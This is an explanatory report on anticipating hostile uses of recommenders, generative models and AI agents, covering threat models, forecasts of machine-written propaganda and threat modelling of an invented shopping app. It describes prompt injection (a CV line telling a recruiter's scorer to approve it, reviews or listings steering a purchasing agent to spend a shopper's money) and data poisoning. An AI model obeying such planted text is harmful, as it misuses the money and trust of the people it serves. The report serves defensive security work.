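# Finding and fixing weaknesses in new information technologies before attackers use them

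## What can be attacked, and why early testing is hard

Computer security is largely the work of finding flaws in software before criminals or hostile states do. Older programs followed rules that a programmer wrote out, but since the late 1990s, technologies whose behaviour comes from data have come into mass use. Recommendation systems order what people see on social media and in online shops. Generative models write text and make images, and AI agents search the web, write software and buy things on a user's behalf. Companies usually release such systems before anyone knows how attackers could exploit them. In the ASU News interview *Anticipating how technology can be manipulated to cause harm*, Nadya Bliss of Arizona State University observed that people soon worked out how to manipulate social media algorithms to spread false information.

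That is one case of hostile use, which means deliberately using a technology against the interests of its users or the public, either by subverting it or by using it as a tool. To anticipate hostile use, defenders have to know how the systems work, because an outsider can interfere with almost every step of their operation.

### How a recommender ranks

A recommender ranks items for a user based on an enormous log of what users have watched, liked, skipped or shared. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* estimates that the record of one person who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years covers more than half a million videos. When that person opens such an app, a quick, rough first step narrows all the posts to a few hundred candidates. A slower model then estimates how likely the user is to engage with each candidate, and the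 system sorts the candidates by that estimate, with some adjustments for variety. The model bases its estimate on similarity. Two users are similar if they engaged with similar posts, and two posts are similar if similar users engaged with them.

Matrix factorisation, one way of doing this arithmetic, became famous through a contest that Netflix opened in 2006 with 100 million film ratings from half a million customers. All the top contestants ended up using it. The ratings form a table with a row for each user and a column for each film, mostly empty because no one has seen more than a small fraction of the films. The method looks for a list of hidden attributes for each film and a matching list of tastes for each user. Multiplying each taste by the corresponding attribute and adding up the products should come close to the ratings already in the table, and the same sum then predicts the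 missing ones. An attribute may turn out to track how funny a film is, although it has no name and no one gave the algorithm any information about humour. The method is too slow for billions of posts, so many platforms instead represent users and posts as points in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where nearness indicates likely interest.

X (2026) gives a current example in the published documentation of its For You feed. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, takes in the user's history of engagement and puts out a probability for each of fifteen actions, from liking a post to reporting it. The feed then sorts posts by

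score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

where unwelcome actions such as blocking or reporting carry negative weights. Take invented weights of 1 for a like, 5 for a reply and −100 for a report. A post with a 10% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a report scores 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.10. It loses to a duller post with a 6% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and no chance of a report, which scores 0.11. Without the expected reports the first post would have won easily. So anyone who can shift one of those predictions, by arranging for accounts to like, reply or report, can in principle reorder the feed.

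### How generative models and agents work

A generative model produces new text, images, sound or video from patterns in its training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, describes how developers build one in stages. They first collect and filter a very large amount of data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections whenever the model makes a mistake. A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. In post-training, developers reward the model for answers that people prefer or that a program can check. Finally, they build the model into a product with a chat window, content filters and perhaps web search.

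Querying the finished model means giving it text to continue. The user's question is only part of that text. The developer usually puts standing instructions, known as a system prompt, before the question, and many products also fetch relevant documents and add them to the text. The model receives all of this as a single sequence.

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read outside material and take actions. It works in a loop in which the model outputs the name of a tool and the details of a command, ordinary software runs the command, and the result goes into the model's input for the next round. A request to book a hotel may set off dozens of rounds, in which the agent opens web pages, compares prices and fills in forms. Strangers wrote those pages, and their text enters the same input sequence as the user's request.

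### The vocabulary of attack

A vulnerability is a condition in a system that lets someone make it do what its owners or users did not intend. A hotel ranking that counts reviews without checking who wrote them has one. Ransbotham, Fichman and colleagues (2016), in *Ubiquitous IT and Digital Vulnerabilities*, describe a study of 2.3 million reviews of 4,709 hotels in which as few as 50 fake reviews could significantly cut a hotel's visibility. (Their own term, digital vulnerability, is wider, and takes in stress and addiction that no attacker intends.)

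A system's attack surface is every point where an outsider can put something in or get something out. For an AI shopping assistant, it would include the chat box, the customer reviews it reads, the web pages in its training data and the answers it gives. Security bodies publish frameworks for listing these points.

A threat model is a written statement of who might attack, what they want, what they know, what they can do and how much they can spend. A short one might read: a rival seller with a few hundred dollars wants its product at the top of a shop's recommendations, can open accounts and post reviews, and has never seen the ranking code. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, breaks these parts down further. An attacker may want to put a system out of service, corrupt its output, extract private information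 or get round restrictions on its use. The attacker's means range from sending queries to altering the model, and their knowledge ranges from almost nothing to a full copy of it. That knowledge can change suddenly. When Twitter (now X) released ranking code, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* noted that people might use the information to game the feed.

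Data poisoning means planting data that a system will learn from to change its later behaviour. Vassilev and colleagues describe a way to do this without a break-in. Some training datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace the old pages with new content.

Prompt injection means placing text in material a model will read so that the model treats it as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, imagines a job candidate who hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring system to approve it for interview. Unlike poisoning, which acts during training and stays in the model, an injection acts while the system is in use, on whatever the model is processing.

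### Attacks on a technology and attacks with it

In all of these examples, someone attacks a technology by making a feed or a model malfunction. Attackers can also use a technology that works as its makers intended. ASU News cites one such case, in which an employee of a large corporation paid out $25 million to scammers who used deepfake software to pose as the chief financial officer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, criminal groups and attackers associated with states already use general-purpose AI in their operations.

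The two kinds occur together in the same systems. Suppose someone running an influence operation (a covert or deceptive effort to change a target audience's opinions) asks a language model for a thousand differently worded comments. Fake accounts post them, perhaps with fake likes bought from commercial sellers. The recommender logs the activity, predicts wide interest and shows the thread to real people. Here the language model is a tool, while the recommender is first attacked and then used to spread the comments. If a developer later collects the thread as training data, the language model becomes a target too. Researchers who work on epistemic security, a society's ability to tell what is true, have to deal with all these steps together.

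Some attacks belong under both headings. Vassilev and colleagues use a separate category, misuse enablement, for cases where someone defeats a model's restrictions to get harmful output from it. The attacker breaks the safeguards in order to use the model in an attack. The distinction is still useful because it helps identify who can act. For example, a platform can discount suspicious accounts in its own rankings, but it cannot repair a company's procedure for approving large payments.

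### Why these weaknesses differ from ordinary bugs

In a textbook software flaw, a programmer has made a mistake in a particular place, and correcting it removes the flaw. SQL injection is the standard example. SQL is the language websites use to query their databases. If a site pastes a visitor's text straight into a query, an attacker can enter text that runs as a command. The fix is a parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database engine cannot execute the text.

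Vassilev and colleagues compare prompt injection to SQL injection, since in both cases instructions and data travel in one channel. David C considers the comparison dangerous. A database engine treats commands and data as different things, so a programmer can enforce the difference. A language model only predicts the next token in a sequence. Training can make it less likely to follow planted instructions, but it has no built-in boundary to enforce, and David C concludes that a complete fix may never come. The two accounts agree on the cause, but David C's caution is the better guide to the remedy, because a developer who expects an equivalent of the parameterised query may wait for it and leave the rest of the system exposed.

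Another difference is that these systems learn from strangers. A recommender depends on the behaviour of people its operator knows nothing about, so it cannot shut that behaviour out. A large language model has too much training data for a developer to read through. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate of 11 trillion tokens for a model with 520 billion parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. Ransbotham and colleagues see this as a general pattern in digital technology, in which the mechanisms that create value also create exposure.

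The behaviour of these systems is also statistical. The Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* explains how a few pieces of tape on a stop sign can lead a self-driving car to mistake it for a green light. The training images show stop signs in varied light and from many angles, but they can't cover the unlimited ways an attacker could alter a sign. The report dates from 2019 and its examples come mostly from image recognition, though the argument applies to any system that generalises from examples. General-purpose models can also give different outputs to the same input, so one failed attack proves little, and testers have to report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. In recommenders, noise can hide an attack. Users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts that most platforms recommend to them, according to the Knight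 First Amendment Institute, so a planted recommendation that users ignore looks like the ordinary ones they ignore.

Finally, there may be no line of code to patch. Leibniz-HBI, a research institute, reports in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that earlier versions of the platform's code openly contained preferences for Elon Musk's posts. It argues that biases in the current version are in the trained model, which learned from engagement data what attracts attention. To remove such a preference, an engineer has to change the data, the training or the weights on the output, and then measure the effect, which can be surprising. In a simple simulation by the Knight First Amendment Institute, making a post 10% less likely to be seen hardly changed its reach, while a 20% reduction cut its reach tenfold.

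None of this makes the older kind of security work obsolete. AI systems are software and have ordinary bugs too.

### The timing problem

The best time to change a system is before many people depend on it. Before launch, the developer of an agent can decide that the agent will never both read strangers' email and make payments in the same session. Once thousands of businesses have built on an agent that does both, removing that ability breaks their products. But before launch there are no victims or records of attacks, so a sceptical manager can reasonably ask why the restriction is needed.

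In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general form of this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, people can control a technology but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", as quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

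The history of SQL injection supports testing early. According to David C, researchers described the attack in the 1990s, and it peaked around 2010, when SQL was a core part of many websites but few had dealt with the risk. Better defaults came only after a decade of breaches. David C fears a repeat as companies build generative AI into most of their applications. In the interview with ASU News, Bliss separates harms that are "justifiably unforeseen", which no reasonable effort would have predicted, from those that are "willfully unforeseen", which developers would have found if they had not rushed to market or considered only the perspective of their own discipline. Early testing can do much to prevent the second kind.

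There is a serious case for waiting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too soon may impose ineffective or harmful measures, while those who wait for proof may leave society exposed. It also finds that tests before release do not reliably predict how a system performs in the real world. For example, in 2018 Facebook's recommender began to rank posts by a measure called "meaningful social interactions", which was meant to favour friends and family over media and brands. By 2019, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, the company had realised that divisive and outrage-provoking posts were gaining reach instead. That result depended on how millions of people and publishers responded to the new ranking, so a laboratory test of the ranking alone would probably have missed it.

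Waiting, however, reveals less about hostile use than about other harms, such as pollution, because attackers hide what they do. Ransbotham and colleagues list the ease of concealing identities and motives among the main ways digital technology makes people vulnerable. If no attacks are reported after launch, there may have been none, or nobody may have noticed them. This fits the view in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that the tension between knowledge and control is more fundamental than Collingridge's sequence of early and late stages.

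Collingridge proposed remedies for his dilemma, but Genus and Stirling complain that writers who cite it often neglect them. They include keeping several technical options open, making systems less sensitive to error and managing entrenchment, the process by which a technology becomes too embedded to alter. These remedies also weaken the case for waiting, which is mostly about binding commitments such as a ban or an expensive redesign. A test commits nobody to either, although it takes money and skilled people, and a false alarm can lead to a bad fix. Early tests are most useful for weaknesses that follow from a system's design, such as a model's inability to separate instructions from data, because testers can demonstrate them before the product has any users. Weaknesses that arise from the reactions of a large public will mostly appear after launch, so the early work on those is to build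 a system that its owners can still afford to change.

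## Forecasting hostile uses of a new technology

Early testing takes money and skilled people, and forecasts of hostile use help decide which technologies to test first, and for which abuses. A full forecast has five steps. The forecasters scan for technologies that are close to wide use, list who would want to abuse each one, and describe how the new capability could lead to harm. They then state what they would observe, and by when, if the forecast came true. When that date arrives, they score the forecast.

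Suppose a company is about to launch an assistant that can hold a phone conversation in a natural voice. Fraud gangs that pay people to phone pensioners and pose as their bank would want it. The assistant would replace the callers, but a gang would still need phone numbers, a way past the company's checks, victims who believe the voice and bank accounts to receive the money. A forecast of this fraud can be scored if it gives a probability for a specific event, such as a 70% probability that banks will report at least 1,000 such frauds by the end of next year. A forecast that the assistant "could enable fraud at scale" is too vague to be proved wrong. The Brier score, a common measure, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The 70% forecast would score (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the frauds appeared and (0.7 − 0)² =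 0.49 if they did not. Lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25.

### Choosing which technologies to watch

The CERT Coordination Center, a security team at Carnegie Mellon University, scanned for risky technologies on behalf of the US Department of Homeland Security. Its *2016 Emerging Technology Domains Risk Survey* (King, Klinedinst and colleagues, 2016) started from a list kept by the research firm Gartner, which tracks more than 2,000 technologies. The team scored the harm that a security incident could do to safety, privacy, finances and operations, each from 0 to 4. On the safety scale, 0 means no injuries and 4 means life-threatening or fatal injuries to several people. A technology qualified if its scores added up to at least 4, wide adoption was no more than about ten years away, and it breached a trust boundary, a point where data passes between parties that trust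 each other to different degrees.

Machine learning scored 0, 0, 0 and 2. The team also judged that it breached no trust boundary, and left it out. A year later Klinedinst, Land and O'Meara (2017), in *2017 Emerging Technology Domains Risk Survey*, gave it 3, 3, 4 and 2 and made it one of three high priorities, although they knew of no real attacks on it. Both surveys used Gartner's 2015 list, so a jump from 2 points to 12 shows how much the result depended on the people scoring. (They also gave smart buildings a 5 on a scale that stops at 4.)

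The later judgement was better. Klinedinst and colleagues expected unusually fast adoption and described the danger of data poisoning. But their scales did not measure damage to public debate, and they excluded misuse of the information that such systems produce, so a propaganda campaign written by a language model would have scored close to nothing.

Joinson, Ryan and colleagues (2026) ran the scan reported in *Technology Trends and Horizon-Scanning Report 1* from September 2025 to May 2026 for CRANE, a publicly funded network of UK cybersecurity researchers. They drew up a list of more than 80 technologies from sources such as Gartner, Deloitte and government research agencies, then cut it to 63. They then used the Delphi method, in which experts give their judgements separately over several rounds. In the first round, 44 people ranked the technologies within groups. In the second, 26 people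 scored the remaining 32 on how much new security research each one needed and how far adversaries could exploit it. AI agents, AI-written software and personalised AI companions scored high on both. Participants in two workshops, one of 21 people and one of 19, then combined technologies with social trends, such as service robots with an ageing population, and traced the direct and indirect consequences.

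The exercise has limits, several of which Joinson and colleagues point out. Repeatedly shortening the list removed technologies that may still matter soon, and the workshops drifted from specific uses towards broad social effects. All but one of the first-round respondents were in the UK, and most were academics. The method is not meant to predict what will happen, but the list gives dates, which AI tools drafted and the researchers edited. It puts mainstream adoption of AI agents and AI-written software at 2030–2035. The date for AI-written software already looks late, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Defenders who trust a date that is too late will start work after the technology has spread.

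### Writing the path from capability to harm

A ranking can show defenders where to look but not how the harm would come about, which scenario workshops try to work out. In 2020 Elizabeth Seger and colleagues published the results of one such project on epistemic security, which the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge ran with the Alan Turing Institute and the UK's defence science laboratory. They call a society epistemically secure if it reliably averts threats to the processes by which people produce, distribute, acquire and assess reliable information. The participants worked through six crises, including a pandemic, an economic collapse, a state campaign of fake news and "epistemic babble", in which the public can no longer tell truth from fiction.

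For each crisis they drew a systems map. It showed adversaries in red, the groups trying to contain the crisis in blue, and the public and other affected groups in green, with links between those who influence each other. Participants then added possible interventions in yellow. Red-teaming here means going through the scenario from the adversary's side and looking for the easiest place to interfere. The map is useful because, as CSER warns, fixing one problem can make another worse. For example, a health agency that gets false posts removed may strengthen a rumour that it is hiding something.

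The think tank Demos and the Turing Institute's security centre, CETaS, repeated the exercise for newer technology. According to the abstract of *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (Seger 2026), the aim was to predict scenarios and test interventions. Thirty experts met in September 2025 and developed four crisis scenarios: a bank run, a chemical attack for which deepfakes blame a minority, a legal system overwhelmed by corrupted digital records, and a foreign power that exploits its control of digital infrastructure.

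*Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger, 2026) describes how hostile states could cause a run on British banks. In the scenario, they spread exaggerated but plausible reports about the banks over a long period. Small, real thefts from accounts then come to light, and the attackers present them as evidence of a cover-up. Deepfakes of trusted financial figures spread the panic, banking apps fail under the rush of withdrawals, and when one bank needs help from the Treasury, people take it as proof of collapse. Part of this scenario has a precedent in 2019, when false rumours on WhatsApp led customers to withdraw money from Metro Bank, which was solvent throughout.

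Defenders can test each step of a path like this, for example by checking how quickly a bank can show customers that a video is fake. The experts proposed seven areas for action, including local news, tools that verify where content came from, and crisis protocols for online platforms. The scenario is weaker as a prediction. Seger writes that similar exercises anticipated communication failures during COVID-19 and dynamics like those of the 2024 Southport riots in England, but this claim is hard to check. CSER published its account of the first project during the pandemic and attached no probabilities or dates to the six crises, and some later event was likely to resemble one of them.

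### A forecast of machine-written propaganda

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry et al., 2023) is a better test because its claims are narrower and enough time has passed to check them. Researchers from OpenAI, the Stanford Internet Observatory and Georgetown University brought together 30 experts on disinformation, machine learning and policy for a two-day workshop in October 2021. The paper, published in January 2023 after further research, presents its authors' views, not a consensus of the workshop.

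They divided an influence operation into its actors, behaviours and content, and asked how language models would change each. The table below lists their seven projections. They describe these as plausible futures, not explicit forecasts, so the last column adds the kind of evidence that would confirm each one.

| Part of the operation | Expected change | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | More propagandists, of more kinds | A rising count of distinct operators |
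| Actors | Propaganda-for-hire firms matter more | Firms run a growing share of operations |
| Behaviour | Campaigns grow in scale | More output from each operator |
| Behaviour | Existing tactics get cheaper | Operators use models for routine work |
| Behaviour | New tactics appear, such as personal chatbots | Campaigns that persuade people one at a time by chatbot |
| Content | Messages become more credible and persuasive | Editors accept the text, and readers' views move |
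| Content | Propaganda becomes harder to discover | Operations run longer before exposure |

A short calculation supports the claims about cost. Let *w* be the hourly wage, *L*<sub>h</sub> the number of posts a person can write in an hour, *L*<sub>r</sub> the number of machine-written posts a person can review in an hour, *p* the share of those posts that are usable, and *c* the cost of generating one. Then *n* usable posts cost

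people alone: *n* × *w* / *L*<sub>h</sub>

model plus reviewers: (*n* / *p*) × (*c* + *w* / *L*<sub>r</sub>)

When *c* is negligible, the model is cheaper if *L*<sub>r</sub> / *L*<sub>h</sub> is greater than 1 / *p*. Suppose writers and reviewers both earn $10 an hour, and a writer produces ten posts an hour, so that 1,000 posts cost $1,000. If a reviewer can read 100 drafts an hour and one in five is usable, the operator needs 5,000 drafts and 50 hours of reading, which costs $500. If only one draft in twenty is usable, the cost rises to $2,000, twice that of human writers. Models have become far more reliable since 2023, so the condition is now easy to meet. But the formula covers only the cost of producing text, not the cost of getting people to read it.

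Goldstein and colleagues include readers in their account of how to stop an influence operation. An operation depends on someone building a capable model, and its operators need access to that model, a way to distribute its output, and an audience they can influence. Defenders can intervene at each of these four stages. Developers could put traceable data into a model's training set so that its output is easier to detect. Providers can restrict who uses a model and for what. Platforms could require proof that a real person is behind an account, and schools and other institutions can teach people to judge what they read. Goldstein and colleagues found no single measure that would be enough, and warned that some need technical breakthroughs or would have unacceptable side effects.

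### What operators did with the models

Most of the evidence for scoring these predictions comes from OpenAI, which helped write them. The company sees only the operators who use its products, and it sometimes has a stake in the subject. For example, OpenAI banned a set of accounts, which it traced to a likely origin in China, that had posted claims that AI data centres were raising families' electricity bills.

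With that caution, the prediction that existing tactics would get cheaper has held up best. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who generated social media posts and asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage activity across several platforms. Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks* summarises an earlier report in which operators in China, Russia and parts of Southeast Asia used AI alongside the older methods of fake profiles, paid advertising and forged documents.

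Commercial firms have also appeared, as predicted. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a campaign from Russia, aimed at Africa and the UK, that looked like the work of a marketing company. But Goldstein and colleagues noted that propaganda firms were already growing before language models were widely available, and a few cases are not enough to show that the firms' share of such campaigns has increased.

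On 8 October 2026 OpenAI described two more ambitious campaigns. The Iranian one used ChatGPT to refine articles about the war between the United States and Iran and to draft emails offering them to editors, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. Almost 100 articles appeared in about a dozen outlets under the names of seven invented journalists. The British site Middle East Monitor ran at least 21 of them and later took them down, according to Mediafax's *Dezinformare cu ajutorul ChatGPT*, which cites NBC News. Goldstein and colleagues had expected this use. They wrote that models would make long articles quick to produce, and that propagandists try to place such articles in reputable publications, where the source is harder to see.

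The Russian campaign still hired real people, although Goldstein and colleagues had expected models to remove the need for them. Such hires had exposed earlier operations by asking questions. The Russian operators set up a research organisation in Latin America, the Social Research Center, and recruited local staff who did not know whom they worked for. Those staff produced most of its original content, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). Six weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) had reported on another front, a supposed expert community based in Israel. Real names and researchers give such fronts a credibility that generated text does not, and this one used misattributed academic research, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin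 content* (2026).

None of the seven predictions covers the main use of ChatGPT in the Latin American campaign, which was to write reports on the operators' own work, according to Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda*. The operators also asked the model to find incidents for which they could take credit, CNA reports. The campaign complicates the prediction that propaganda would become harder to discover. Investigators can no longer rely on finding the same text pasted into many accounts, because a model can vary its wording. But operators who use a company's chatbot leave a record with that company, unlike those who run an open model on a private computer. In this campaign, the operators' reports helped OpenAI to identify the front organisation.

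One-on-one persuasion has so far appeared in fraud. Digital Watch describes a romance scam run from Cambodia that targeted young men in Indonesia and used automated chatbots to keep conversations going. Operators evidently find the technique practical, but the case doesn't show whether it changes political opinions.

Restrictions on access have had a limited effect. ChatGPT refused to help a person linked to Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). Digital Watch reports that related efforts continued with other tools. A refusal by one provider can delay an operation without ending it.

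### Adoption is not effect

None of this shows that machine-written propaganda changes what people think. In May 2024 OpenAI reported on five operations and concluded that its products had not meaningfully increased the operations' audiences, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI disrupts threat actors that were using its AI models*. OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo explained in an interview carried by Michigan Public (2024) that operators will struggle if they cannot put their content in front of people in a credible way, however much of it they have.

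The October 2026 campaigns reached people. OpenAI rates operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6, and it gave the Iranian campaign a 4 and the Russian one a 5, the first 5 since it began publishing such reports. The Russian campaign got a 5 because of evidence that politicians in several countries responded to it in public. In one case described by Mediafax, operators posing as a regional education authority in Peru persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement collaborated with the Nazis and killed Poles. The Polish press covered one of the events, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then proposed barring from Poland anyone who expresses support for Bandera.

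That is a real political effect, but language models seem to have contributed little to it. The deception depended on a false identity, teachers who acted in good faith and an old grievance. Where the operators relied on volume, they did poorly. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* reports that the Iranian campaign's batches of social media comments drew little engagement and that both groups' internal reports appeared to inflate their results. Operators can also buy engagement, which researchers have tested on live platforms. A Breakout Scale score, even a 5, reflects only how far a campaign spread and who reacted. To find out whether the campaign changed anyone's view of Ukraine, researchers would have to survey people who saw the material and comparable people who did not.

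Experiments suggest that language models can write text persuasive enough for covert campaigns. Goldstein and colleagues cite one in which articles written by GPT-3, a model from 2020, persuaded readers nearly as well as articles from real campaigns. But participants in an experiment read what the researchers give them, while an operator first has to get people to read the articles. The cost calculation left out this step.

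### Do such forecasts inflate the threat?

Sceptics have good reason to doubt these forecasts. Organisers invite people who already worry about a technology and ask them what could go wrong, and nobody is penalised for a false alarm. Seger writes that the bank run has not happened yet because the right combination of factors has not aligned, but no number of years without a bank run could count as evidence against that claim. Press coverage can also overstate the threat. The agency story in The Straits Times presents the October campaigns as proof of how easily states can spread sophisticated propaganda "on a mass scale", but it also reports that the Iranian articles ran in small and medium outlets.

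Goldstein and colleagues took the risk seriously, listing the technology's weaknesses and leaving open whether propagandists would invest in it. They were right about adoption, but later evidence gives little support to the larger fear of mass persuasion by machine, so the objection holds in a limited form. The other exercises underestimated the technology. King and colleagues gave machine learning 2 points out of 16, and Joinson and colleagues probably dated AI-written software too late. The harm from an exaggerated forecast also depends on how people use it. A company that runs a two-week test because of one loses two weeks, but a government that restricts anonymous speech online does much more damage, so a forecast used to justify such restrictions should meet a higher standard.

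Vagueness is the more common fault, and three of the seven predictions are too vague to score. Nobody counted propagandists before language models spread, so nobody can say whether there are more now. The prediction that hired firms will become "more important" includes no measure of importance. The third prediction is that propaganda will become harder to discover, but if it has, some of the evidence is necessarily missing. The prediction about persuasion needs to be split in two, because getting an editor to accept an article is different from changing readers' opinions.

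These forecasts could all be more precise. For example, a forecaster could give a probability that commercial firms will run at least half of the influence operations that the largest platforms expose in 2028. Forecasts about how often operations are discovered need a different test, because even a perfect count of exposed operations leaves out the ones that stayed hidden. Researchers could run harmless fake campaigns and record how many the platforms catch.

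## Mapping the attack surface

Forecasts of abuse, such as fraud through shopping assistants, may not show where in a particular product the abuse would start. Teams use threat modelling to look for those places. The people who build and run a system meet, draw a diagram of it, mark what outsiders can reach and decide what to test first. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, recommends that platforms and AI researchers do this early in product design, so that they can test remedies before release.

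Suppose a company is building a shopping app called Pannier, where thousands of independent sellers offer goods. (The app and its figures are invented.) Its generative recommender picks the next item to show by generating the item's identifier piece by piece, as a language model generates text. A language model summarizes each product's reviews. A purchasing agent takes requests such as "reorder dog food, under $30", compares products and pays with the shopper's saved card.

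### Drawing the flow of data

A threat modeling session usually starts with a data flow diagram. Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, list the diagram's four kinds of parts: external entities such as customers, processes that transform data, stores that hold it, and flows that connect the rest. They drew a diagram of a small company's software that turns customers' emails into market reports. Even that modest system had 10 processes, 7 stores and 27 flows.

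On Pannier's diagram, a shopper's review goes into the review store. The summariser reads the store and writes a summary, which the agent reads when comparing products before it sends an order to the payment service. A stranger's review could therefore affect what is charged to someone else's card. Another path forms a loop in which clicks and purchases go into a log, the recommender learns from the log every week, and its suggestions lead to more clicks and purchases, including those that agents make.

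Next, the team marks the trust boundaries, where material from outsiders meets material the company controls. Conventional software can often check data at the boundary and treat it as safe afterwards, for instance by accepting only a number in a quantity field. Such a check doesn't make free text safe for a language model, because the text may contain instructions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which reviews 21 permission systems for agents, therefore drops the traditional separation between data flow and instruction flow and treats them as a single "task flow".

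A workable rule is to give any text the trust level of its least trusted input. Pannier's own model writes the summaries, but it bases them on strangers' reviews, so the team marks the summaries as untrusted. The most important boundary is then between the agent and the payment service.

### Going through the diagram with STRIDE

With the boundaries in place, the team can go through the parts one by one using STRIDE, a Microsoft checklist named after the initials of six classes of threat. Spoofing is posing as someone else, as when a fraudster opens a shop in a known brand's name. Tampering is altering data, such as the prices in the catalogue. Repudiation is denying an action, as when a shopper disowns an order and Pannier's records can't show whether the shopper or a planted sentence caused it. Information disclosure would occur if the agent revealed a home address, and denial of service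 if a flood of enormous reviews tied up the summariser. Elevation of privilege is gaining powers one should not have, as when a reviewer's text makes the agent spend another person's money.

Recent versions adapt the list to AI. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) keeps the six classes but widens them, so that tampering includes skewing the statistics of the training data. *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds a seventh class for attacks on agents, such as prompt injection and unsafe use of tools.

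These adaptations still leave gaps. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied three AI threat-modelling methods to the email system and compared the results with a list of ten major risks in language-model applications, nine of which were relevant. The method based most directly on STRIDE missed prompt injection, which the other two identified. No method found any threats in five of the nine relevant categories, including weaknesses in components from outside suppliers and "excessive agency", which means giving a model more power than its task needs. Excessive agency is probably the main danger in Pannier's agent.

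The test covered one system, and researchers applied the methods instead of the company's developers, so the gaps may differ elsewhere. Still, one developer who read the results said the team would not have caught data leaks through cloud services on its own.

STRIDE also works poorly for attacks that many people carry out together. A seller might hire 50 people to praise a kettle, each with a real account, a real purchase and permission to post. No single review is clearly spoofing or tampering, so an analyst who examines them one at a time may find nothing wrong.

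### Who can write to each input, and at what price

The team now lists who can put something into each flow that crosses a boundary. *A Deep Dive into Fairness, Bias, Threats, and Privacy in Recommender Systems* (Roy, Ding and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four groups around a recommender: the consumers who receive recommendations, the providers whose items appear in them, the system's owner, and people affected without taking part. For Pannier, the team should add the advertisers, the human moderators, the supplier of the language model, and anyone who writes a web page the agent reads.

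NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, helps describe what each of them can do. For generative systems, it distinguishes four capabilities: control of training data, control of resources that a model reads while in use, control of the model itself, and query access, which is the ability to send the model questions. One review on Pannier can give an attacker the first two, because the summariser reads it today and it becomes training data if the company later trains a model on its reviews.

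The 2025 edition of the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues was still current in November 2026, according to its official page, which carried a notice of an error. It covers agents in half a page and describes security research on them as at an early stage. NIST (2026) has since listed a series of documents on security controls, including one for AI agents. The taxonomy also leaves out ordinary cyberattacks by design, so a team that relies on it alone will overlook attacks that use stolen passwords.

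The cost of a fake review depends on who buys it. Suppose a Pannier seller wants 50 good reviews of its own $20 kettle, the number that made a difference in the hotel study. It gives each helper $20 to order a kettle, plus a $5 fee, and ships an empty box. The seller gets the $20 back, less the app's 15% commission of $3, so each review costs $8 and 50 cost $400 before postage. A rival planting 50 bad reviews of the same kettle doesn't get the purchase price back, so it pays $25 for each, or $1,250, less whatever it recovers by reselling the kettles.

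The price of an attack should include what the attacker could lose. A seller can hide an instruction to Pannier's agent in its own listing for almost nothing. But if the seller's account earns $20,000 a year and has a one-in-five chance of being lost, the expected cost is $4,000 in the first year. A fraudster using a throwaway account bought for $300 risks only that $300.

### The attacker's goal, knowledge and budget

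The EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, lists money, political influence, espionage and disruption as the motives of hostile actors. The Belfer Center describes an easily overlooked form of disruption, in which an attacker triggers false alarms until the operators switch off a security system, then launches the real attack. On Pannier, someone could make the fake-review filter block thousands of honest reviews until the company turned it off.

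Three attackers are enough for a first session. The first is a seller with $2,000 who wants more sales for months to come and must keep their account. The second is a fraudster with $3,000 who wants cash within days and will abandon every account afterwards. The third is a state with $2 million and a year, which wants parents to believe that a foreign brand of baby formula is contaminated.

The team should also specify how much each attacker knows about the system. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack black-box if the attacker knows almost nothing, white-box if they know everything, and gray-box in between. The seller has a gray-box view because it can see its own sales figures change. The team should then repeat the exercise assuming the attacker knows everything. White-box attackers are rare, but a defence that withstands one doesn't depend on former employees keeping the system's details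 secret.

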